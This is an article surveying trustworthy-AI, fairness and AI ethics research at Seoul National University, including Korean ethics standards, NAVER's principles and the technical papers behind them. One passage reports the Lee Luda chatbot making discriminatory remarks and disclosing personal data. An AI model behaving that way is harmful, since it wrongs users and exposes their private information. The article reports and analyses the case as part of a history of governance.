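# Trustworthy AI, fairness and AI ethics research at Seoul National University

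## The research groups and the first ethics principles, 2017 to 2021

Seoul National University (SNU) is a national research university in Seoul, South Korea. Several groups there study whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are fair, understandable, reliable and respectful of privacy, qualities that researchers usually group under the term trustworthy AI. Engineers and statisticians develop ways to measure these qualities, while lawyers, philosophers and communication researchers study what they should mean and who should enforce them. Much of this work took shape between 2017 and 2021, when the Korean government and Korean technology companies were writing their first AI ethics principles, and some SNU researchers helped write them. Those principles were voluntary, but Korea has since passed a framework law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. In August 2026, the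 government replaced its first national ethics standards with new ones.

### The groups and the terms they use

The AI Institute of Seoul National University (AIIS) dates from 8 November 2019, according to AIIS's *Timeline*, and supports research groups across the university. AIIS's *Groups* lists ten, in subjects including machine-learning theory, drug development and linguistics. One of them, the Center for Ethical, Legal, Social Issues in AI (AI ELSI Center), works mainly on ethics. Its director, Hyundeuk Cheon (also spelled Chun), is a philosopher of science and a professor of Science Studies affiliated with the philosophy department.

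Two groups that are not on AIIS's list matter as much to this history. The SNU AI Policy Initiative (SAPI) is a law and policy programme active since 2017. Yong Lim, a law professor who specialises in antitrust, consumer protection and technology policy, runs it as the AI lab of SNU's Center for Law and Economics. The Center for Trustworthy AI (CTAI) began in 2022 with support from the National Research Foundation, a public funding agency. Its researchers want to turn findings about risks and public attitudes into metrics that developers can use, according to CTAI's *Who We Are*.

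These groups overlap more than the organisation chart suggests. Lim and Haksoo Ko, another SNU law professor, both belong to the AI ELSI Center, so SAPI's director also belongs to an AIIS group. AIIS lists a February 2021 webinar with the internet company NAVER as one of its own events, although NAVER names SAPI as its partner for that launch. The SNU-CMU Human-Centered AI Research Center opened on 13 February 2025, and its first joint projects include one on detecting social bias in models that handle both images and text, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Launches Human-Centered AI Research Center with Seoul National University*.

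Four terms recur in the work of all these groups, illustrated here by a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. The model is fair if it does not put applicants at an unjustified disadvantage because of a sensitive attribute such as sex or age. It is explainable if the bank can tell rejected applicants, in terms they can follow, what led to the rejection. It is robust if it keeps giving correct decisions when someone mistypes a form or when economic conditions change. It protects privacy if the bank uses applicants' personal data only for proper purposes and outsiders cannot recover the data from the model.

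### The AI ELSI Center's complaint

The AI ELSI Center grew out of dissatisfaction with how Korean institutions were writing AI ethics. Its members wrote in *선도혁신연구센터*, AIIS's Korean-language directory of its research centres, that ministries and technology companies had each begun drawing up their own charters, but that many of these were too narrow or drew too little on expertise from different fields and the views of civil society.

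They named no charter, but there were several candidates. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance co-written by SAPI's Yong Lim, describes the early ones. Kakao, which runs the country's leading messaging app, published an Algorithm Ethics Charter in January 2018. Later that year, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) and two other bodies issued a charter and guidelines based on publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Samsung Electronics published its own principles in 2019.

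The centre's members proposed to begin with research. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and social scientists would analyse the issues together and then study particular fields, including medicine, the military, finance and law. They would also compare foreign guidelines with one another and with Korean circumstances, and use the comparison to prepare principles that Korean organisations could put into practice. This approach is sensible because a rule about who is responsible for a medical system's mistake may not suit an autonomous weapon, and a short charter covering both would probably not settle the question for either.

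The plan did less to address the other half of the members' complaint, that citizens' groups were absent from the charters. It gave these groups no defined part in the programme. All seven researchers whom AIIS lists for the centre are academics, and the centre promised to pass its views to academia, industry and policy authorities.

The centre's later work does follow the interdisciplinary part of the plan. Its members joined a three-year project to develop safety guidelines and evaluation criteria for generative AI, according to the HFPsych Lab, a participating SNU psychology group. They also studied how AI ethics is taught. In *인공지능 윤리교육의 현황과 과제*, Han, Yoo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 34 instructors of AI ethics at Korean universities and found that most courses were undergraduate electives or general-education classes, usually taught by lecture. The instructors thought they were meeting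 their goals but reported too few teaching materials, too few full-time staff and little public interest. Because these 34 instructors were judging their own courses, the shortages they reported are probably more reliable than their view that they were meeting their goals.

### A philosopher's argument about work

Cheon's *자동화와 의미있는 일* (2025), a paper on automation and meaningful work, is an example of the centre's philosophical research. Cheon distinguishes two kinds of replacement by machines that people often conflate: total replacement, in which the machine does all the work and the worker leaves, and collaborative replacement, in which the machine takes over part of the work and the worker stays. The paper is mostly about collaborative replacement and what happens to the job that remains.

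To answer it, Cheon adopts the fitting fulfilment theory as his account of what makes work meaningful. On that theory, roughly, an activity is meaningful when a person finds it fulfilling and it is worth finding fulfilling. It isn't enough for the person to enjoy the activity, or for the activity to be valuable if the person doesn't find it fulfilling.

Cheon then turns to the philosopher John Danaher, who argued in 2019, and again with Sven Nyholm in 2021, that automation creates an "achievement gap". For example, a loan officer who used to judge applicants may now mostly confirm a model's recommendations. The bank may lend better, but the officer contributes less to the result and can take less credit for it. If achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, the officer's work has lost meaning even though the officer keeps the same job and salary.

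Cheon accepts that achievement is essential to meaningful work, but his Condition-Process-Achievement framework adds the conditions under which people work and the process of working. On his view, the bank could give the officer the difficult cases and the credit for them, and the work might still be less meaningful, for instance because software now times every decision or because the officer no longer talks with applicants. Giving the officer the cases and the credit would repair the damage if achievement were all that mattered.

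A defender of Danaher could reply that bad conditions make work unpleasant or unjust but not meaningless, and that Cheon has widened the idea of meaning to cover most of what makes a job good. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on whether conditions and process add meaning of their own or matter only because they help people achieve things. The fitting fulfilment theory gives Cheon a partial answer, since a person can find a worthwhile process fulfilling whatever its outcome.

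### The 2020 AI Ethics Standards

The government's own document came closest to addressing the complaint that charters were too narrow. The National Strategy for AI, announced in December 2019, had called for standards of trustworthy AI but did not specify their content. According to Park, Cho and Lim, an expert group then compared Korean and foreign principles, published a draft and collected opinions from stakeholders for a year.

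The general public had much less time than that. Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that MSIT and a government research institute released the draft on 27 November 2020, planned a public hearing for 7 December and would take comments by email until 15 December, eighteen days after the release. The government issued the final version on 23 December, at a meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

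The ministry told reporters that it had consulted experts in AI, ethics and law from universities, industry and civic groups. Neither Jo nor Park, Cho and Lim name these experts, so no SNU member of the expert group can be documented.

The highest value in the standards is humanity. Under it are three principles: human dignity, the public good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. The standards then list ten requirements.

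- guaranteeing human rights
- protecting privacy
- respecting diversity
- preventing harm to people
- publicness
- solidarity
- data management
- accountability
- safety
- transparency

Privacy is the only one of the four terms in the loan example that the list includes by name. The closest matches for the other three are respect for diversity (fairness), transparency (explainability) and safety (robustness). The list includes no measure for any of them, so a bank could endorse all ten requirements without learning how to test its model.

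Park, Cho and Lim regard the content as fairly conventional and close to guidance that public and private bodies had already issued elsewhere, but they find the attitude to industry distinctive. The standards were to create a self-regulatory environment while "avoiding constraints on both AI R&D and industrial growth", and were not to burden companies unfairly in the pursuit of legitimate profit. The OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics* has two similarly modest objectives, to create a basis for public discussion of AI ethics and to build public trust in the technology.

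### Promotion first, regulation later

From this and other documents, Park, Cho and Lim describe Korean policy in general as a promote-first, regulate-later approach. A December 2016 plan for an "intelligent information society" did mention ethics and law, but policy in the following years concentrated on data, networks and AI as engines of growth, and officials worried that early rules would stifle innovation. They found that even the national ethics document of 2020 made industry growth a primary goal.

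Korea was meanwhile active in international ethics work. For example, it chaired the expert group that drafted the OECD's 2019 AI principles. According to the paper, there was little tension between this work and Korea's voluntary approach at home, since most international texts were also voluntary and put hardly any pressure on Korea to regulate.

They also identify three turning points in the Korean debate. The first, a Robot Ethics Charter that the government drafted in 2007, seems an odd choice because it never got beyond a draft and had little effect. They suggest this was because most Korean robots worked in factories, where the public did not meet them. The second is the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The result was a considerable shock, but it left people more fascinated than afraid.

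The third is the case of Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old female student. ScatterLab launched it in December 2020, the same month the government issued its ethics standards. It drew hundreds of thousands of users in under a month, then heavy criticism for discriminatory remarks and for disclosing personal data. MSIT scheduled a public seminar on AI ethics for 2 February 2021. Koo's *Seeking Human-Centered AI* links the seminar to the controversy.

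In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's data protection authority, fined ScatterLab. Park, Cho and Lim call this the first time Korean authorities used existing law to correct a failure of AI governance. They add that the scandal made government and industry take trustworthiness more seriously but did not end the preference for self-regulation.

The reading fits the policy documents well. It fits the Lee Luda case less well, because the older privacy law already gave regulators the power to act against ScatterLab, which the new ethics standards did not. "Regulate later" describes Korea's approach to rules written for AI, but not all the rules an AI company had to obey. Lim also took part in the history he helps to tell, because SAPI began advising NAVER on its principles before the standards existed.

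### NAVER's five principles

NAVER, which operates Korea's most popular search engine, is the best-documented case of a company regulating itself, and SNU lawyers were involved from the start. In its first joint report with SAPI, NAVER dates the cooperation to 2018, when it began consulting outside experts through SAPI and attending SAPI's conferences and seminars.

Drafting of NAVER's principles began in early February 2020. SAPI supplied reference material and advised the company to start from its most important values and to gather opinions from inside and outside. NAVER's policy research department then worked with SAPI on a study of the company's technologies, services and philosophy, which became the foundation for the principles. Technical managers reviewed a draft in November 2020.

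One of their objections was that a clause on "designing a reliable and safe service" used a Korean word for "reliable" that readers could also take to mean "trustworthy", a much larger promise. After long discussions with SAPI, NAVER cut the word and promised only to account for safety when designing its services. An online staff meeting followed on 3 February 2021, and NAVER and SAPI presented the principles to the public on 17 February.

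NAVER (2021) contains five principles. The first prioritizes human-centered values and describes AI as an everyday tool for people. The second concerns diversity and discrimination. The third is about balancing the explanations owed to users against the convenience of a service. Under the fourth, designers should consider safety at every stage. The fifth covers users' privacy and data security.

NAVER says it "will endeavor" to avoid unjust discrimination, to give users reasonable explanations and to protect privacy beyond what the law requires. It commits more firmly to providing services that do not cause harm, but the accompanying explanation refers to threats to life and physical injury. That would not clearly cover insults from a chatbot, a problem Korean newspapers had reported on widely a month earlier. The third principle is unusual in that its title sets explanation against convenience,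 and the balance between them is left to depend on context.

Park, Cho and Lim take the similarity between company principles and official guidance as a sign of the government's influence. This is hard to establish for NAVER, because its managers were already reviewing a draft in the month the ministry released its own, and both could have borrowed from the same foreign examples.

### CHEC and the telephone calls to older people

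To apply the principles to its products, NAVER first set up an internal mailing group for questions about AI ethics, as it reported in 2022. Later that year it introduced the Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations, or CHEC. According to NAVER's *For AI that will positively benefit our lives* (2024), the company's policy staff and the planners and developers of a service discuss its ethical aspects together, from first planning until after launch. They consider how the service may affect society, agree on improvements, and use what they learn to make the principles more concrete. NAVER insists that this is consultation and not one-sided inspection. It presented CHEC at the United Nations in Geneva in December 2024, at an event that SAPI co-hosted, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*.

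The fullest example concerns CLOVA CareCall, a service that began in 2020 as automated phone calls asking people under COVID-19 monitoring about their symptoms. In May 2022 NAVER officially launched a version that calls older and middle-aged people living alone once or twice a week and chats with them about meals, sleep and outings. It can refer back to earlier conversations, for example to ask whether a visit to the doctor took place. If a person misses two calls in a row or mentions something worrying, the system alerts a local official.

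NAVER (2022), a case study written with SAPI, applies the five principles to CareCall. Under human-centeredness, it addresses a fear that talking to a machine would deepen people's isolation. It argues that CareCall responds with empathy, and cites a survey in a district of Busan in which 89.9% of older respondents felt comforted after using the service and 94.9% wanted to continue. The survey is evidence that users liked the calls, but showing whether they became less lonely would require measuring loneliness and comparing them with people who received no calls.

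For diversity, the developers worked on recognising regional dialects and unclear pronunciation, and decided not to give the caller a fixed age or gender. For safety, they favoured dialogues written by people over machine-generated ones on health topics, and retrained the model when they found problematic remarks. For privacy, users give separate consent to the processing of health information, and CareCall keeps only general facts about them so that it seems familiar but not intrusive.

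The hardest choice concerned explainability. Users ought to know that they are talking to a machine, but NAVER judged that a reminder in every call would spoil the emotional benefit. Local officials therefore explain the service when people sign up, and CareCall mentions that it is an AI where the conversation allows. It must not speak as if it had a body, and if someone asks its age, it replies that it is an AI and has none. In balancing explainability and convenience under the third principle, NAVER gave more weight to convenience. This approach may not work for users with failing memory, who may forget the official's explanation within a few weeks.

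It is unclear how far the CareCall case shows CHEC in use. In Futurium's *AI for people*, a text for a European Commission website, NAVER describes CHEC and then gives CareCall as its example of designing a service by the principles. But the same text dates CHEC to November 2022, about six months after the new CareCall launched, and the original case study does not mention CHEC. The consultation is therefore very unlikely to have shaped the first design, although the case deals with the questions it would cover. NAVER and SAPI report no feature that the company dropped or delayed on ethical grounds, and both had helped to write the principles they were applying.

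CHEC has since become more formal and now covers safety as well as ethics. NAVER (2026), the second version of the company's AI Safety Framework, dated 7 July 2026, makes "CHEC 2.0" the company-wide structure through which service teams apply its safety rules. A service must pass an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards if it is in a field that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact and its expected effect on people is large. Service teams carry out the rules, an AI Safety Center founded in March 2026 guides them together with a risk management group, and the board of directors makes the final decisions. NAVER still lists SAPI as a partner for work on AI policy, but does not include it in any of these three layers.

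## Measuring fairness and explaining decisions, 2022 to 2025

The Center for Trustworthy AI (CTAI) wants to give developers metrics they can calculate, whereas NAVER's consultation relies on people discussing a product. According to CTAI's *Our Project*, the center's researchers produce these metrics by combining legal and ethical evaluation with engineering. Developers would apply them when they prepare data, train a model, correct its results and monitor it after release. For the bank in the loan example, a ban on discrimination might become a limit on the gap in approval rates between men and women who would repay. The bank could check that gap before launch and every month afterwards. CTAI also wants its metrics to vary by field and use, so the limit for lending need not apply to medical screening.

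### Why CTAI found existing standards too abstract

CTAI's researchers reviewed the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European bodies that write technical standards for the EU's AI Act. They concluded that standards often cover only general ethics, or lack metrics specific enough for developers to consult while building a system. They attributed this to a focus on what causes problems in all AI systems. They considered NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework the best of those reviewed because it calls for organisations to identify the context in which they use a system and the resulting risks, but it did not identify the particular social harms in each field.

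The complaint is accurate, but such documents are partly meant to be general. A framework that covers both hospitals and banks has to leave the limits to people who know each field, and CTAI has taken on setting them one field at a time. CTAI also wrote its criticism of Europe before the EU had adopted the AI Act, when the European standards were still a plan.

The Center for Trustworthy AI (CTAI) divides its work among three groups: fairness and safety; transparency and explainability; and robustness, security and privacy. Its director, Eun-Ju Lee, is a professor of communication, and she writes in *Director's Greeting* that the staff also come from engineering, statistics, law, economics and philosophy. CTAI has published two different timetables. *Our Project* dates the first phase to 2022–2025 and the second, which turns to generative models, to 2025–2029, while *Our Research* gives 2022–2024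 and 2025–2028.

The group names in the Center for Trustworthy AI's *Publications* are only a rough guide to what the papers cover. The transparency group includes a study of fair clustering and a method for making robust training fairer. Not everything on the list comes from SNU, since the center's *Research Staff* also has a section for KAIST, another Korean university.

### Z-Inspection, an assessment by a panel of experts

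Roberto Zicari, a database researcher and adjunct professor at SNU, is a member of the Trustworthy AI Lab at its Graduate School of Data Science. He leads the international team that devised Z-Inspection, in which experts from several fields examine one system at length. This is nearly the opposite of the approach at CTAI, which seeks numerical measures. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) identifies "resistance to simplifications" as the strength of Z-Inspection.

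The method's three phases are Set Up, Assess and Resolve (*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, 2026). *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with XPRS, a tool from the same graduate school that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many variants. Doctors normally see only the total, but XPRS shows how much particular genes and variants contribute to it.

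The panel began by writing scenarios of who would use XPRS, when and for what, and compared the developers' claims with the evidence. It then split into three working groups: one on ethics, law and human rights, one on healthcare, and one on technology. The groups worked separately to avoid biasing one another, and each described the problems it saw in its own words. After reading one another's drafts, they restated their findings using the four principles and seven requirements of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, so that all three groups shared the same terms. Finally, the panel recommended changes for the developers to make.

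The healthcare group's main worry was that nobody had defined when in a patient's care a doctor would consult XPRS, or for which decision. Its members thought a chart of genes could be correct but useless in a short consultation, and nobody had tested whether XPRS helped doctors explain risk to patients. The developers had trained XPRS on Korean and Japanese data, so the technology group asked for a warning whenever a patient fell outside those populations, but added that doctors who see too many warnings may ignore them all. The group judged XPRS not yet ready for clinical use.

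A metric would probably not have revealed the first of these problems, since a tool can predict well and still have no defined purpose. But the panel proposed suspending XPRS if accuracy fell below a "medically acceptable threshold" and did not specify that threshold, which is the kind of gap CTAI hopes to fill.

The assessment was also not an outside audit, since Seunggeun Lee, who directs the Trustworthy AI Lab, sat in the healthcare group, and members of the development team joined several of its meetings. This suits a method for improving a design, but a regulator would want a more independent assessment. The human rights analysis was weakened by its starting point, a list of risks that ChatGPT had generated. The group found the list hard to discuss because no member could explain the entries.

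### Fair clustering

One paper on CTAI's list, about clustering, illustrates what measuring fairness involves. Clustering automatically sorts records into groups of similar ones, without anyone labelling them first. A bank might cluster its customers and send each cluster a different offer. If one cluster is almost entirely men, few women will get its offer, even if the bank never looked at anyone's sex.

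*Fair Clustering via Alignment* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prevent this. Three of its four authors work in statistics at SNU, and the fourth, Sangchul Park, is a law professor there who has argued against uniform AI laws.

Their measure of fairness is balance. Suppose the bank has 60 customers from group A and 40 from group B. A cluster with 27 people from A and 3 from B has a balance of 3/27, or 0.11. A cluster with 18 and 12 has a balance of 12/18, or 0.67, the same ratio as among all 100 customers. A clustering's balance is that of its least balanced cluster. Here it cannot exceed 0.67, because any cluster with more than its share of group B leaves too few for the others.

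The method builds on K-means, a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the data and assigns each person to the nearest. A lower average squared distance between people and their centres means tighter clusters. It is difficult to keep this distance low while holding every cluster to the right proportions.

Kim and colleagues solve this by matching people across the two groups. If the groups are equally large, the algorithm can pair each person in A with one in B and send both to the same cluster. Every cluster then has equal numbers from each group. For a pair at positions x and y with a centre at μ, the average cost splits into two parts:

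(‖x − μ‖² + ‖y − μ‖²) / 2 = ‖x − y‖² / 4 + ‖(x + y)/2 − μ‖²

The first term on the right is the penalty for matching the two people, which depends only on how far apart they are. The second is the ordinary K-means objective for a single point halfway between them. For instance, if x is 2, y is 6 and the centre is 5, the left side is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the right side is 4 + 1 = 5. Kim and colleagues prove that every perfectly fair clustering of equal groups corresponds to some set of pairs, so a search over pairs and centres covers all the fair solutions.

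If A has 60 people and B has 40, they can't all be paired one to one, so the algorithm matches each member of B with the equivalent of one and a half members of A. The midpoint becomes a weighted average, 0.6 times the position in A plus 0.4 times the position in B.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. It holds the centres still and finds the cheapest matching, counting both the distance between matched people and the distance from their averaged point to the nearest centre.
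2. It holds the matching still and runs ordinary K-means on the averaged points, which moves the centres.

It repeats these steps until the centres stop changing. Older "fairlet" methods match people by similarity once, before clustering, so they can't revise a match that makes the clusters worse. In an illustration with eight points, both approaches were perfectly fair, but the older one scored 10.22 on the clustering objective and the new one 9.82, where lower is better. Matching is slow on large datasets, so Kim and colleagues process the data in batches of 1,024 people.

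They tested the method on three public datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute in Adult and Census and marital status in Bank. The table compares it with ordinary K-means and with FRAC, which had the lowest cost among the competing methods that came close to perfect balance. Each cell gives balance, then cost.

| Dataset | Highest possible balance | Ordinary K-means | FRAC | Fair Clustering via Alignment |
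|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.494 | 0.223 / 0.295 | 0.490 / 0.340 | 0.493 / 0.328 |
| Bank | 0.649 | 0.325 / 0.208 | 0.642 / 0.307 | 0.645 / 0.264 |
| Census | 0.969 | 0.024 / 0.403 | 0.954 / 0.537 | 0.962 / 0.477 |

On Census, ordinary K-means produced at least one cluster with about 40 people of one gender for each person of the other. The new method removed nearly all of this imbalance but raised the clustering objective (lower is better) by 18%. The increase was 11% on Adult and 27% on Bank. On Office-31, a collection of photographs, a competing method grouped images more accurately (70.0% against 67.6%), but its clusters were less balanced.

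A variant of the algorithm lets the user exempt a chosen share of matches from the fairness requirement, but someone still has to decide how much balance is enough. Kim and colleagues, a team of statisticians and a lawyer, mention non-discrimination law only in general terms and do not derive the share from any statute. They also caution that clusters with equal proportions can still be unfair to individuals. Because a person's cluster depends partly on the match, two customers with almost identical records can end up in different clusters.

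Balance also requires distinct groups. For continuous attributes such as age, *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) offers a way to measure fairness without sorting people into groups.

### When two definitions of fairness disagree

Balance is one of many definitions of fairness, and a system can improve on one while getting worse on another. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this in programs that classify photographs of faces. Three of the paper's four authors work at SNU, and the fourth, Sanghyuk Chun, works at NAVER AI Lab. Sumin Yu has also been a consultant to an AI ethics guideline task force at SAPI since August 2025, according to Yu.

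They compared counterfactual fairness with group fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires that the program's answer stay the same if only the person's sex were changed. Group fairness, in the version they used, requires that among people with the same true label, such as blond hair, each answer be equally common for both sexes. Earlier studies of data in tables had suggested that a program with counterfactual fairness would also have group fairness under certain conditions.

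Testing this on images required photographs of the same person as the other sex. Since none exist, the researchers used an AI image editor to alter faces from two standard collections, CelebA and LFW. Five people then judged whether each edit had changed sex-related features, such as facial hair and jawline, and left the rest alone. Only 230 of the 720 edited pairs from CelebA and 144 of the 632 from LFW passed. Five other people checked these pairs and found that the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in at least 96% of them.

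The programs had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Counterfactual pairing, one of the training methods, trains a program to treat the original and edited photos alike. The table gives the CelebA results. "Sex flips" is the share of answers that change when the editor changes the person's sex, and "group gap" is the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label get a given answer.

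| Training | Accuracy | Sex flips | Group gap | Hair-length flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 points | 15.27% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 points | 20.37% |
| The researchers' own method | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 points | 10.85% |

Counterfactual pairing cut the number of predictions that flipped when a person's sex was changed by three quarters, but slightly widened the gap between groups. On the LFW face dataset, flips also fell, from 18.06% to 9.20%, while the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points.

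The last column suggests the reason. Hair length correlates with sex in these photographs, but facial hair or a jawline does not cause it, so an edit that changes a man into a woman leaves his hair short. A program that learns to ignore the edited features can rely more on hair length instead. When the researchers edited hair length alone, the program trained by counterfactual pairing changed its answer more often than the ordinary one. They also proved that in a counterfactually fair program, sensitivity to such a trait puts an upper limit on the group gap, so heavy reliance on hair length permits a large gap but does not guarantee one.

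Their remedy uses the ordinary program as a teacher because it relied less on hair length. A new program learns to reproduce the average of the teacher's internal responses to each original and its edited version. This cut the group gap by more than two thirds and kept most of the gain in counterfactual fairness, but lowered accuracy by about two and a half points.

The study's results suggest that a rule requiring fairness without saying how to measure it would be inadequate. A company using the program trained by counterfactual pairing could truthfully report that a change of sex altered only one answer in forty. A regulator who compared the sexes would find a gap of 51 points, larger than in a program with no fairness training. To be enforceable, the rule would have to name the statistic and the largest gap allowed, and it would be safer to require more than one statistic. The evidence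 is limited, because it comes from only 230 photographs and the task was recognising blond hair, which is not a decision about anyone's life.

### Explanations made of named concepts

A fair decision may still be impossible to explain. Many methods try to explain an image classifier's answer after it has been given, and these explanations can be wrong. Concept bottleneck models, in the form that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make the explanation part of the decision. The model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing pattern and leg colour, and then uses them to identify the species. A person can read the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

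Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) addressed a weakness in this design in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They observed that a photograph often doesn't show a concept clearly, but the original model learns to answer yes or no regardless. Every photograph of a species carries the same labels, so a bird's tail is labelled with a certain colour even when it is out of view. Two of the authors, Eunji Kim and Sangha Park, are on CTAI's staff list in SNU's electrical engineering department.

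Their version represents each concept as a cloud of possible positions (a normal distribution) rather than a single point. To calculate the probability that a concept is present, the model draws samples from the cloud and measures how close each is to two reference points, one for "present" and one for "absent". A larger cloud means more uncertainty. A clear view of a buff-coloured leg produces a small cloud near "present", while a photo with no leg in view produces a large one somewhere between the two points. The model combines the clouds to predict the species, so uncertainty about the leg carries over into the species prediction.

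They tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its species accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 70.8% for the original design, and both predicted concepts with 95.6% accuracy. The concept embedding model reached 75.9% on species, but its concepts can carry extra information. Covering part of a picture usually raised the new model's uncertainty, and the model made more errors on pictures with higher uncertainty.

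The uncertainty also helped people choose which concepts to correct. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first improved the answers faster than correcting them in random order. Accuracy eventually reached 100%, but this is less impressive given that all photographs of a species share the same labels, so a complete set of corrected concepts almost identifies the species.

Later work has concentrated on leakage, a problem that Kim and colleagues had acknowledged but not solved. Leakage occurs when a model encodes extra information in a concept's value because this improves its final answers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which the named biopsy concepts do not cover. The model may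 encode signs of spread in its value for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases this extra information, and the recommendation may change for no medical reason.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that a model can predict a concept correctly and still use it to carry other information. The 95.6% above therefore does not rule out such leakage. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), human corrections can even make a leaking model less accurate.

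Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage if it learns concepts separately from the final task and passes on only a yes or no for each. The SNU model does learn them separately, but it passes on richer numerical descriptions, so leakage is possible. Researchers have not settled how harmful this is, and one paper is titled *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Leakage could lead a bank to tell a rejected applicant that the reason was "high existing debt" when the model had used that concept to store the applicant's neighbourhood.

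## Robustness, privacy and the testing of generative models, 2023 to 2026

### Adversarial training and the worst-protected class

An image classifier may be fairly accurate on all kinds of pictures until someone tampers with them, and then get some kinds wrong far more often than others. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to narrow this gap. Five of its six authors work at SNU.

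Image classifiers react to changes that people can't see, so an attacker can make a program label a cat as a dog by altering pixels very slightly. In adversarial training, the usual defence, the algorithm looks for the small change to each training photo that shifts the model's answer most, then adjusts the model so that the answer shifts less. The adversarial margin limits the size of the change.

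Adversarial training protects some classes of image much better than others. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model trained on it with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, correctly classified 49.8% of attacked pictures overall but only 21.3% of those of cats, its worst class.

Earlier remedies held back the easy classes in general to help the hard ones. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model mostly mistook attacked images of cats for similar animals such as dogs, and seldom for objects such as trucks. They trained one model on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cats and four kinds of object. Cats were the hardest class for the first model and the easiest for the second. They also proved, for a simplified two-class case, that the harder class's errors fall as the classes move further apart.

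DAFA (Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training) therefore shifts protection mainly between similar classes. Every class starts with a weight of 1. After 70 rounds of ordinary adversarial training, the algorithm compares each pair of classes and moves some weight from the easier to the harder one:

weight moved = P(easier class, when shown the harder) × P(easier class, when shown the easier)

Both factors are average probabilities in the model's answers. Suppose a model shown cats assigns a probability of 20% to "dog" and 2% to "truck", and assigns 50% to the right answer when shown dogs and 70% when shown trucks. The cat class then gains 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 in weight from dogs but only 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014 from trucks. A higher weight makes errors on a class count for more in training and also widens that class's adversarial margin.

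The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that each model classified correctly on three datasets.

| Dataset | Average, TRADES | Average, DAFA | Worst class, TRADES | Worst class, DAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.80 | 49.05 | 21.31 | 30.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.60 | 25.08 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| STL-10 | 31.36 | 29.98 | 7.73 | 10.73 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class rose by nine points, while average accuracy fell by less than one. Weighting the errors produced most of the gain and by itself raised worst-class accuracy to 28.1%. On CIFAR-100, the worst class still had almost no protection.

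*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) treats DAFA as one of several earlier methods, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) proposes another way to weight the classes. *GF-Score* (2026) is closer to CTAI's aim of giving developers metrics, because it measures the gap between classes in a trained model without retraining or attacking it.

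### Computing on encrypted data

People who use a model in the cloud normally have to let its operator read their input, and adversarial training does not change this. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result, which only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. A credit-scoring company could in principle score a loan applicant this way without seeing the applicant's income.

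One of the main schemes comes from SNU. Jung Hee Cheon, a mathematician, leads AIIS's theoretical AI group and should not be confused with Hyundeuk Cheon, the philosopher who directs the AI ELSI Center. In 2017 he published the scheme with three co-authors, and it now goes by their initials, CKKS. Cheon, Kim and colleagues, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, start from the fact that secure encryption of this kind needs a small random error. Applying the secret key sk to an encrypted message c gives

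⟨c, sk⟩ = m + e (mod q)

where m is the message, e is the error and q is a very large number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Older schemes kept the error apart from the message so that they could recover the message exactly, which made rounding very expensive. CKKS lets the error occupy the last digits of the message, and treats it like the rounding error that ordinary computers make with decimals.

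For example, suppose a user wants to multiply 1.5 by 2.25 and first multiplies both numbers by 1,000. With errors of 1 and −2, the encrypted values stand for 1,501 and 2,248, and their product is 3,374,248. In a step called rescaling, the server divides this by 1,000 and rounds it to 3,374. The user decrypts the result and reads it as 3.374, when the exact answer is 3.375. Real systems use far larger scales, so the error is much smaller. Cheon and colleagues proved that an encrypted calculation loses at most one bit more precision than the same calculation without encryption.

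The server can add and multiply thousands of numbers at once because one encrypted message holds a whole list. Programmers replace other functions with polynomials, which introduces further approximation. Each rescaling also makes q smaller, so the server can do only a limited number of multiplications before it must refresh the encrypted message. This step, called bootstrapping, is slow and adds its own error, as *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes.

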